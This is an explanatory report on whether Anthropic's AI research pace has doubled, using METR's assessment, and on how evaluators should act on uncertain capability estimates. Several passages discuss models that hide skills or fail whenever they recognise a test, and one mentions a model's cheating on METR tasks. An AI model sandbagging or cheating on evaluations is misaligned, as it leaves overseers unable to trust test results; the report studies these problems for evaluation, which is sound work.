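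The reasoning split has an advantage over a break chosen by search because it matches a known change in how developers built models. But the researchers chose it in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to have done well. A forecaster in mid-2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for them, so the prediction test probably overstates how well this curve predicts. The evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence that this curve describes the speedup correctly.

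### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The most detailed public attempt to measure a further change of pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees, spent eleven weeks inside the company and conducted about fifteen interviews. The team also saw scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and internal records of AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

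METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as saying that this amounts to about two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year.

METR's overall judgement is slightly different. It believes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Outsiders can discuss the AECI estimate, but they have to take the rest of the evidence largely on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

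METR's AECI estimate varies considerably with the method, from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable alternatives, and is 1.4 with models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Whether the pace appears to have doubled depends as much on the baseline as on the recent scores. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, before reasoning models appeared, and ends in October 2025, well after they did. If Epoch AI's description is right, a single line through that period averages a slow part and a fast part. Suppose Anthropic gained 10 points a year in one half and 20 in the other, for an average of 15. A recent pace of 28.5 points a year would then be 1.9 times the average but only 1.4 times the pace in the faster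 half.

The threshold in Anthropic's policy is twice the fastest rate of progress over at least three generations of models developed with little help from AI. A baseline that includes an unusually slow stretch would make the threshold look closer than it is. METR lists such a baseline among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration.

### The chance that the ratio is above 2

According to Mowshowitz in thezvi, Anthropic's own estimate in the Mythos 5.2 system card was 1.88, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28. He adds that 32 of 100 refits of the trend gave 2 or more.

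An interval can be turned into an approximate probability if the analyst assumes that the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve. This is a lognormal distribution, and it suits ratios because halving and doubling then count as equally large changes. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so for METR's estimate:

standard deviation = (ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) / 3.92 ≈ 0.159

distance from 1.9 to 2 = (ln 2 − ln 1.9) / 0.159 ≈ 0.32 standard deviations

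About 37% of a bell curve lies more than 0.32 standard deviations above its centre, so the ratio has about a 37% chance of being above 2. The same calculation gives about 24% for Anthropic's estimate.

These figures come from curves centred on the published best estimates. But neither interval is symmetrical around its best estimate, even on a logarithmic scale. The midpoints are 2.05 for METR's interval and 1.92 for Anthropic's, and centring the curves there raises both probabilities.

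| Estimate | 95% interval | Chance above 2, centred on the best estimate | Chance above 2, centred on the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 | 37% | 56% |
| Anthropic, 1.88 | 1.62 to 2.28 | 24% | 32% |

The 32 refits out of 100 agree with the last figure in the table. With only 100 refits, that share has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points.

These percentages don't include the uncertainty from the choice of baseline, break date or models. They also assume that all ratios were equally plausible beforehand on a logarithmic scale, which many specialists did not believe. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The two estimates provide little confirmation of each other because both rely on Anthropic's index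 and largely the same models.

### Models the public has not seen

Before METR published its assessment, Anthropic estimated the ratio at 1.7 in the system card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR says its figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. If Anthropic's estimate had the same relative uncertainty as METR's, including those models raised the chance of a ratio above 2 from about 15% to 37%.

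Those models also affected the choice between a jump and a new slope. Mowshowitz argues in thezvi that, with public models alone, one could still claim that Mythos Preview had brought a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models continued to pull away from the old line, which a single step can't explain. This continued divergence separates the two columns of evidence in the earlier table. Outside analysts had to wait to see it because the unreleased models were inside the company.

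Analysts can compare slopes fairly only if they date all the models in the same way, but unreleased models have no release date. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training its internal Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. If an analyst plots older models by release date and these new ones by the end of training, the new ones appear too early and the recent slope comes out too steep. For example, suppose the index gains 26 points in a year and the last model is plotted two months too early. The slope from the start of the year to that model is then 31 points a year, which would turn a ratio of 1.9 into almost 2.3.

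It is also unclear which model the threshold applies to. Mowshowitz writes that METR's estimate extends to Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. He adds that METR tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the released one. A system card's claim that a particular model does not double the pace could therefore be true even if the company is moving faster with its best internal model.

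### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

A slope ratio measures the change of pace, whatever caused it. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, before AI's contribution grew.

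Anthropic's policy requires only that automation could plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, so a share anywhere near 80% is enough. However, the policy also requires the rate to be double what Anthropic would otherwise expect, and the exact share matters if "otherwise" means without AI's help.

At a total ratio of 1.9, the extra pace is 0.9 times the old rate. If 80% of this is due to AI, other causes contribute 0.18, and without AI the company would have moved at 1.18 times the old rate. AI would then have multiplied the pace by only 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. For AI to double the pace with an 80% share, the total ratio would have to reach about 2.7, and METR's interval implies only about a 2% chance that it has. If AI's share were 90%, a total of 2.25 would be enough, and the chance would be about 14%. The answer therefore depends more on an uncertain guess about AI's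 share than on whether the total ratio is 1.88 or 1.9.

The 1.9 is also close to an average for the past year, so if the pace rose steadily from the old rate over that year, it would now be 2.8. uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes METR's warning that it may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. METR also warns there that its estimate could be too high, because AECI concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to verify.

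### Staff surveys and merged code

Surveys of researchers and counts of their code are easier to collect than a trend in capability, but they don't measure how fast capability is improving. In the example from Anthropic's policy, more computing power and more efficient methods contribute equally to a normal year's gain. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, methods must improve three times as fast as before for the total pace to double, and 2.8 times as fast for it to reach 1.9 times normal.

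In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because an individual's productivity gain does not equal the company's. In a May 2026 review, METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and called it little evidence about overall risk (METR, 2026).

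People report smaller gains in the value of their work than in its speed. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found a median self-reported change of 1.4 to 2 times in value and 3 times in speed. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The direction agrees with the trend in AECI, but METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains.

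Nobody has to estimate merged code, the code a company has accepted into its software, from memory. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before 2025. He also notes that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

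A simple calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose research output is proportional to code raised to the power s, where s is coding's share of research, and other work stays the same. If s is one third, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much research. But if AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, the eightfold increase in lines is really a fourfold increase in code, and output grows only 1.6 times. Even a true doubling of researchers' output would fall short of the 2.8 times the AECI trend seems to require, unless methods had also improved for other reasons.

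These results make it hard to believe that AI has had no effect on Anthropic's research, but they can't determine whether the total ratio is 1.5 or 2.5.

### Whether Anthropic had met its threshold

Anthropic's public position changed quickly during the autumn of 2026.

| Date | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Research is significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2" |
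| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 system card | Acceleration "in line with current trends" |
| Late September | Opus 5.5 system card | A speed-up of at least 1.5 |
| Before 5 November | Haiku 5.5 system card | A slope ratio of 1.7 |
| 2 November | Amended stock-market filing | The company may soon reach the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | A slope ratio of 1.88, threshold not reached |
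| 10 November | Amended stock-market filing | Threshold met, based on expected models |

The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but still called it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

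METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

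On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 still rated the risk from automated research as low and the model as well below the company's human researchers. Two months later, the Mythos 5.2 card concluded that using the new model internally did not double the pace of the company's research. The best estimate and most of the refits are below 2, which supports that conclusion. The model also seems far from meeting the policy's other condition, replacing the company's whole research staff. METR tested an early version and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's research, although the model reportedly solved most of an internal set of research tasks that each represent about a month of academic work.

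Mowshowitz objects in thezvi that nobody can confidently deny a doubling when a third of the refits show one. He thinks Anthropic should have treated the threshold as met. He also thinks Anthropic may have deliberately weakened the released model to stay under the twofold threshold, but his only evidence is that an earlier version was better at AI research, which could have ordinary causes. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of her colleagues' assessment and the company's policy.

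The critics are right that the estimate can't exclude a doubling. With the precision of Anthropic's interval, the best estimate would have to be 1.73 or lower to leave only a 5% chance that the ratio is above 2, and 2.31 or higher to leave only a 5% chance that it is below 2. With METR's wider interval, the limits are 1.54 and 2.60. Both published estimates are well inside these ranges. The AECI trend therefore supports Cotra's stronger claim no better than it supports Anthropic's denial, though METR staff had also seen evidence that the public has not.

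The policy's wording offered a way to avoid this problem, because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Anthropic published its registration statement for a stock-market listing on 26 October and first amended it on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company then said it might soon reach the threshold, but had not found that any current model exceeded it.

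Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic amended the statement again on 10 November, one day after releasing Mythos 5.2. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic states that it has met the threshold. It bases this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on its observations of current ones.

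The filing and the system card are compatible if the card covers only current models. But someone who read only the card would have misunderstood the company's position a day later. The filing doesn't confirm Cotra's reading either, since it contains a forecast that the ratio will pass 2, not a measurement showing that it has. Companies can also face legal claims for leaving a known risk out of such a filing, which gives them a reason to declare a threshold met early.

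Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, responded to METR on 5 November that many of its conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and its position under the policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

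Anthropic warned investors in the filing that it had previously failed to identify significant accelerations until after they had happened. This is a good reason to let expectations count. In the earlier example, an analyst with perfect knowledge of the old trend needed about ten months to tell a doubled slope from a jump. By then, the developer would have made about twenty months of progress at the old pace.

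## Whether evidence can decide or only shift belief

The two published estimates of Anthropic's research pace imply roughly a 24% and a 37% chance that it has doubled. People could accept both figures and still disagree about whether the company has to treat its threshold as crossed. Part of that disagreement is about the true value of the slope ratio, and evidence can make some values more plausible than others. The rest is about where the threshold should be and what to do while the ratio is uncertain. That depends on how bad a missed danger would be compared with an unnecessary delay. People will answer differently depending on how much they care about safety, useful products and staying ahead of rivals, and benchmarks don't measure how much weight each should get.

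### Reweighting the candidates

The earlier examples compared two candidate values, so the analyst could apply Bayes' rule by multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. With more than two, the analyst multiplies each candidate's prior weight by the probability of the data if that candidate were true, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. The table shows the results for five possible slope ratios that start out equally plausible, using METR's estimate of 1.9 and the spread calculated earlier. The last two columns show what the weights would be if further estimates, independent of the first and equally precise, also came out at 1.9.

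| Candidate slope ratio | Before | After one estimate | After two | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 20% | 2% | 0.2% | Below 0.001% |
| 1.6 | 20% | 22% | 17% | 0.3% |
| 1.9 | 20% | 40% | 56% | 98% |
| 2.2 | 20% | 26% | 24% | 1.4% |
| 2.5 | 20% | 9% | 3% | Below 0.001% |

When the likelihoods overlap, every result is possible under every candidate, so no result can reduce a positive weight to zero. A candidate that starts with zero weight also stays there, so someone who was certain at the outset won't change their mind, whatever the scores.

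In this strict sense, noisy scores only shift belief. But after ten independent estimates, the chance of a ratio above 2 would be 1.4%, and few people would consider the question unsettled. Evaluators rarely have ten independent estimates, and the two for Anthropic overlap so much that they provide little more information than one would.

### When opinions merge

Two people can correctly apply Bayes' rule to the same data and still disagree because they started from different priors. A classic theorem, proved by the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962, gives a condition under which this disagreement fades. If two people watch the same endless stream of data, and neither rules out anything to which the other gives some chance, each can be certain that their forecasts of everything still to come will end up practically identical. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to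 Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) describes such people as rational and "not too opinionated".

The condition is stricter than it sounds, because it covers patterns in the whole infinite sequence of results. One evaluator might be certain that a model succeeds on exactly 2% of attempts, and another might be certain that the rate is exactly 10%. Both allow for any result in the next thousand attempts, but each rules out the other's long-run rate, so they will never agree. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that opinions generally don't merge unless the condition holds.

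Even when evidence eventually brings people to agree, it can take a long time. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives an example using coin flips, which could equally be a model's attempts at a task. A sceptic expects 11% heads, an optimist expects 89%, and the coin's true rate is 65%. After 600 flips, 64% of them heads, their forecasts for the next flip differ by only about 1 percentage point. But the probabilities they give to a statement about the future can still differ by up to 23 points, down from 99 at the start.

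After 600 shared flips, the sceptic and the optimist still disagree most about whether the long-run rate is above roughly 64.1%. The sceptic gives this a probability of about 38% and the optimist about 62%. That 23-point gap would matter if the danger threshold were at that rate, because they would nearly agree on the rate but not on whether it was above the threshold. The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, so reducing it to 5 points would take about 14,000 flips.

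The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the two evaluators will agree on the truth. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, on its usual Bayesian reading, the theorem concerns only a Bayesian's own beliefs. If neither evaluator has considered that a model might hide an ability, their beliefs can converge on the same wrong answer.

When evidence is limited, it can even move people's opinions further apart. Nielsen and Stewart show in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that this happens when the evidence has a likelihood ratio below 1 for one person and above 1 for the other. For example, a new model might score much lower on a hacking test than its predecessor. One evaluator thinks such a drop is four times as likely if the model is below the threshold. Another suspects that dangerous models hide their skills, and thinks the drop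 is three times as likely if the model is above it. If both started out 50% confident that the model was above the threshold, the first is now at 20% and the second at 75%, though neither has reasoned incorrectly. A control that showed how capable models behave in the test could help settle which likelihood ratio is right, but more scores from the same model might not.

### Hypotheses that predict the same scores

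A model that lacks a skill and one that has it but fails whenever it recognises a test will produce the same test results. The likelihood ratio between these two possibilities is 1 for any result, so more attempts don't change the odds. Econometricians call this non-identification. The merging theorem doesn't solve the problem because it is about forecasts of the data, and two evaluators can agree completely about what the next test will show while disagreeing about whether the model has the skill.

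Kaur gives a simple proof that the same problem affects the step from tests to real use. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to only one kind of request. If the test almost never includes that kind but real users send almost nothing else, the model can give no harmful answers on the test while nearly every answer in real use is harmful. An evaluator therefore cannot use a clean result to set an upper limit on harm in real use without assuming something about how test requests relate to real ones. Kaur also compared two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Most of those queries were ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

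The economist Charles Manski handles this kind of problem by reporting the whole range of answers that fits the data, then showing how each added assumption narrows it. In Kaur's case, 520 prompts produced no harmful answer, which bounds the harm rate for prompts of that kind at 0.57%. If such prompts make up 90% of real use and nobody has tested the other 10%, the overall harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 10.5%. If the evaluator assumes that the harm rate for untested requests is at most five times the bound for tested ones, the upper end falls to about 0.8%. With a danger line at 1%, the model is below the line under that assumption but could be on either side without it. With a line at 15%, it would be below the line either way, so non-identification doesn't always prevent a decision.

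Bounds of this kind show which assumption supports the conclusion, though they don't supply the missing information. Similarly, Freiesleben and Zezulka ask benchmark users in general to write down the assumptions that connect a score to a claim and look for evidence for and against each one, because any doubt about an assumption carries over to the claim.

### A capability that moves during the measurement

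Averaging many measurements works well if they all measure the same quantity. For data that arrive over time, the corresponding assumption is usually stationarity, which means that the statistical properties of the process don't change. A developer's pace of research isn't stationary if AI is speeding it up. The performance users can get from a released model also changes as they find better prompts and tools, even if its weights stay the same.

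Suppose an evaluator measures a capability once a month, with a measurement error that has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the capability stays constant, averaging 100 measurements reduces the uncertainty to 0.3 points. If it also drifts unpredictably, with a standard deviation of 1 point a month, old measurements go out of date. Even the best weighting then leaves an uncertainty of about 1.6 points, however long the series is, which is roughly what three or four measurements taken at the same time would give. To reduce it further, the evaluator has to measure more often or more precisely.

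Capability thresholds can also change. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects developers to keep revising them because society is adapting to AI systems. For example, if software makers use AI to find and fix flaws in their own products, an AI system with the same hacking ability will do less damage than it would have a year earlier.

### Thresholds with no exact position

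The earlier discussion of the danger line assumed that it had an exact but unknown position, which a trial could help to find. Some thresholds may have no exact position. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, for example, refers to exploits in "many" hardened systems. Suppose that a model has broken into 12 such systems. Two evaluators who agree on every fact about the model could still disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold, if one takes "many" to mean at least 10 and the other at least 20.

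Even the word "capability" is vague. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes one philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A success rate of 99% is surely reliable and one of 5% surely isn't, but no percentage clearly separates the two. Philosophers disagree about whether a vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can discover or no exact boundary at all, but in either case an evaluator can't find one by testing more.

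Vague thresholds are common. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the thresholds in use as largely qualitative. Stelling and colleagues criticise one developer's framework for proposing to check accuracy on public biology benchmarks without specifying what level of accuracy would be concerning.

This kind of vagueness is easier to fix than a lack of evidence, because the people who wrote the threshold can choose a number, though they need to do so before the test. They could define "many" as ten systems within a month, on a budget of $100,000. The number would be partly arbitrary, as speed limits are, but evaluators could then find out whether a model had reached it.

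### Acting on a probability

A developer has to act or not act while the probability is somewhere between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold. If the developer acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. If it doesn't act, the expected cost is p × the cost of a miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when:

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

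Dividing both sides by the cost of a false alarm replaces the two costs with the loss ratio, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. The developer should then act when:

p > 1 / (1 + loss ratio)

| Loss ratio | Act if the probability is above | At 24% | At 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Don't act | Don't act |
| 2 | 33% | Don't act | Act |
| 4 | 20% | Act | Act |
| 10 | 9% | Act | Act |
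| 100 | 1% | Act | Act |

If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, a developer has to act on the 37% estimate but not on the 24% one. If a miss is four times as bad, the developer has to act on both. The choice of estimate affects the decision only if this loss ratio is between about 1.7 and 3.2. Someone who thinks a miss would be ten times as bad as a false alarm doesn't need to know which estimate is better.

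The loss from a miss here is how much worse the outcome is than if the developer had acted. If the available safeguards would prevent only a little of the harm, the loss ratio is lower than one calculated from the total harm.

The rule also treats every model above the line as equally dangerous. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) gives a more general version, in which the analyst multiplies the gain or loss from acting under each candidate by that candidate's probability and acts if the sum is positive. Using the weights after one estimate in the first table, suppose that acting loses 1 unit if the ratio is below 2, gains 1 unit if it is 2.2 and gains 5 units if it is 2.5. The sum is −0.65 + 0.26 + 0.45, or about +0.07, so acting is slightly better. If acting gained only 1 unit at 2.5 as well, the sum would be −0.29, so not acting would be better. The 9% chance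 of the worst case therefore changes the decision, and an evaluator who reports only the probability that the ratio is above 2 omits it.

Researchers can estimate how many people an attack would harm, or how much a three-month delay would hurt a company and its customers. How to weigh one against the other is a moral question, and developers often answer it without saying so. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that capability thresholds contain an implicit tolerance for risk, and recommends erring on the side of safety when data are scarce. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that these thresholds use capability as a proxy instead of stating how likely and how severe the harm would be. For misuse, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes starting from expected harm and working back to the capability.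 It also separates the inputs based on outside data from those that are still guesses until experts estimate them.

Developers who follow this advice could count the same caution twice. A company may set the threshold low because a miss would be terrible and then, for the same reason, act at a low probability of having crossed it. It would then be acting on a small chance of reaching a level that is itself well short of dangerous. To avoid this, it can set the threshold at its best estimate of where serious harm begins and include caution only in the loss ratio.

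Some people reject this approach because they see no defensible prior. Abraham Wald proposed choosing the procedure whose worst expected loss is smallest. On the earlier test with averages of 50% and 60%, if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, his rule gives a cut-off of about 53%, with 29% false alarms and 7% misses. An evaluator with the same loss ratio and a prior of 20% would use a cut-off of 55%. Wald showed that his rule usually amounts to assuming the least favourable prior, which is about 38% in this example. Jeffrey calls the rule the counsel of extreme pessimism, though he accepts that people should sometimes be as cautious as possible.

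### How much a clean result must show

The loss-ratio rule also determines how strong the evidence from a test without successes has to be before a developer can release a model. The odds of a crossing must end up below 1 divided by the loss ratio. Since the final odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, Kaur derives this requirement:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (loss ratio × prior odds)

If a regulator considers a miss 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds that the model is dangerous, the likelihood ratio has to be 0.01 or lower. This is the bottom row of Kaur's claims ladder, where a developer needs 915 clean prompts if the dangerous harm rate is 1%. If the regulator considered a miss only 4 times as bad, the developer would need 276. A lower prior also reduces the number, so a regulator who starts at a 20% probability of danger and keeps the ratio of 100 would ask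 for 639.

Some tests can never meet the requirement. In the earlier example with a 10% chance that the test cannot bring the capability out, the likelihood ratio never falls below 0.1. Starting from even odds, no number of failures can justify release if the loss ratio exceeds 10. A regulator with a ratio of 100 should ask for proof that the test can bring the capability out before asking for more prompts.

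### When another test is worth its cost

A new test has value only if some result would change what the developer does. Its value is the expected loss from deciding now minus the expected loss from deciding after the test.

Suppose that the probability of a crossing is 37%, a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit and a missed crossing causes a loss of 2. The expected loss is 0.63 units if the developer acts now and 0.74 if it doesn't, so it would act. A test that is wrong 16% of the time in each direction would raise the probability to about 76% after a positive result and lower it to about 10% after a negative one. The developer would then act only after a positive result. Its expected loss would be 0.22 units, with 0.10 from false alarms and 0.12 from misses. The test would therefore reduce the expected loss by about 0.41 units, and would be worth running if the losses from running it, including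 any delay, were smaller than that.

| Loss ratio | Value of a test with 16% errors | Value of a test with 7% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At a loss ratio of 10, the weaker test is worthless. A reassuring verdict would leave a 10% chance of a crossing, and the developer has to act at anything above 9%. High stakes are usually a reason to test more, but a weak test adds nothing if the developer would be cautious whatever the verdict. (An evaluator who uses the exact score instead of a yes-or-no verdict could get some value from an extremely low one.)

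Regulators need an answer to this question before they can require a test. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) reports that workshops held on the subject by the European Commission's AI Office found no clear, scientifically grounded method for deciding when requiring an evaluation is proportionate. The paper suggests that a suitable evaluation should at least detect meaningful changes in a model's performance and relate closely to the risk being evaluated. Both properties make a test more likely to change a decision. The calculation above could serve as a method, but it needs a prior, error rates and a loss ratio, and in most cases nobody has agreed on any of them.

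### Does a verdict need a value judgement?

Philosophers of science debated this question about scientific hypotheses in general long before AI developers had thresholds. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) starts from the claim that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk".

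Jeffrey replies that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all, but should report probabilities and let others decide. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate a monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child, so no single acceptance or rejection suits both. Both can use the same probability, because each can weigh it against the consequences of being wrong.

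Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argues that a scientist who reports a probability of 37% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 37%, which still requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answers that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he counts the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends a version of it for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. For instance, an evaluator whose private view is "somewhere between 20% and 60%" may have to enter "low", "medium" or "high" on a form, and that choice can affect what happens next.

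Douglas's reply, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), is the most troublesome for AI evaluation because it concerns choices scientists make before they have a probability to report. Her main case is a study of whether dioxin, a pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, seven experts settled the unclear cases by majority vote. An expert who calls every borderline growth harmless will make dioxin look safer than one who calls them all cancers.

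Douglas's scientists also disagreed about whether dioxin has a safe dose. The lowest dose in the study produced no significant increase in tumours. But with only 50 rats per group, the study could not have detected an increase of one percentage point, so the apparent threshold might have been only its detection limit. Countries that assumed a real threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't.

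METR had to make a similar choice about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon was 11 hours or more than 270 hours depending on how METR scored cheating. A policymaker who receives only a final probability can't undo a choice like that. METR published the results under the different scoring rules, so readers can see how much the time horizon depends on the choice.

However, evaluators shouldn't bias their estimates towards danger at every step. If a grader, an analyst and a forecaster each double the odds of a crossing as a precaution, a 10% chance becomes 47%, and a decision-maker who then applies a loss ratio adds caution a fourth time. Douglas herself limits the role of values to weighing the consequences of error where the evidence is uncertain. She agrees with Hempel that wanting something to be true is never a reason to believe it.

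A yes-or-no threshold is close to the kind of case that best suits Rudner's argument. Jeffrey concedes that in industrial quality control, accepting a hypothesis and acting on it are easy to confuse because everyone knows what action will follow. A safety framework also attaches actions to the verdict, so somebody has to give one. Under the loss-ratio rule, a developer that believes there is a 37% probability that the threshold has been crossed, but declares it not crossed, is acting as if a miss were less than 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. At 24%, that ratio would be below 3.2. This doesn't show what Anthropic's loss ratio was, because the company also had other evidence and was judging a particular model.

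Jeffrey's argument against a single verdict still applies when one threshold triggers several duties. Protecting a model's weights from theft may be a small burden compared with the harm it prevents, while halting development is a large one. If the loss ratio is 4 for security and 1 for halting, a developer facing a probability of 37% should strengthen its security and continue training. A single yes or no would be wrong for one of the two duties. The developer could instead have evaluators report a probability, along with the choices they made in estimating it, and set a separate probability in advance for triggering each duty.

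### Verdicts without a prior

The error-statistical view, associated with the philosopher Deborah Mayo, holds that evidence can do more than shift probabilities between hypotheses. Evidence can warrant a claim if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. This approach requires no prior probability and produces a verdict on the claim.

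The claim that Anthropic's pace has risen to more than 1.3 times its earlier rate has passed a severe test, as far as random error goes. If the true slope ratio were only 1.3, METR's main method would have produced an estimate of at least 1.9 less than 1% of the time. The claim that the pace has not doubled has passed only a weak test. If the ratio were exactly 2, the method would have given an estimate above 1.9 about 63% of the time, so a result this low would not be surprising. The claim that the pace has more than doubled has even weaker support. Like the earlier percentages, these figures don't account for uncertainty from the choice of baseline and models.

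A well-designed test can also justify a reassuring conclusion. If a suitable control has shown that a dangerous model would succeed on 10% of attempts, that model would have a 97.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 35 attempts. If the tested model fails all 35, a proponent of this view would accept that its success rate is below 10%.

Bayesians object that a verdict can pass a severe test and still probably be wrong. If one model in a hundred has crossed a threshold, and a test is wrong 5% of the time both for models that have crossed it and for those that haven't, about 84% of its alarms will be false. An error statistician can answer that the 84% describes models in general, not the evidence about the model tested. That answer is reasonable in a dispute about what the evidence shows, but less so for a developer that has to deal with the consequences of every false alarm.

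The approach doesn't remove the value judgement either, because someone has to decide how severe a test must be. Rudner quotes the statistician Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of this style of testing, as calling the choice of which error to avoid "a subjective matter". Evaluators do at least make the choice when they design the test, before anyone knows whom the result will suit. Sometimes neither claim will pass a severe test, as with the doubling at Anthropic. A policy that allows only yes or no then needs a default answer, which whoever writes the policy must also choose before the test.

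## How developers and regulators act on uncertain results

When tests cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, some developers already treat it as if it had. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this. Under this rule, a developer that wants to use lighter safeguards has to show that the model is below the threshold. In practice, the developer acts even when the probability of a crossing is low, as someone with a high loss ratio would.

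### Claude Opus 4

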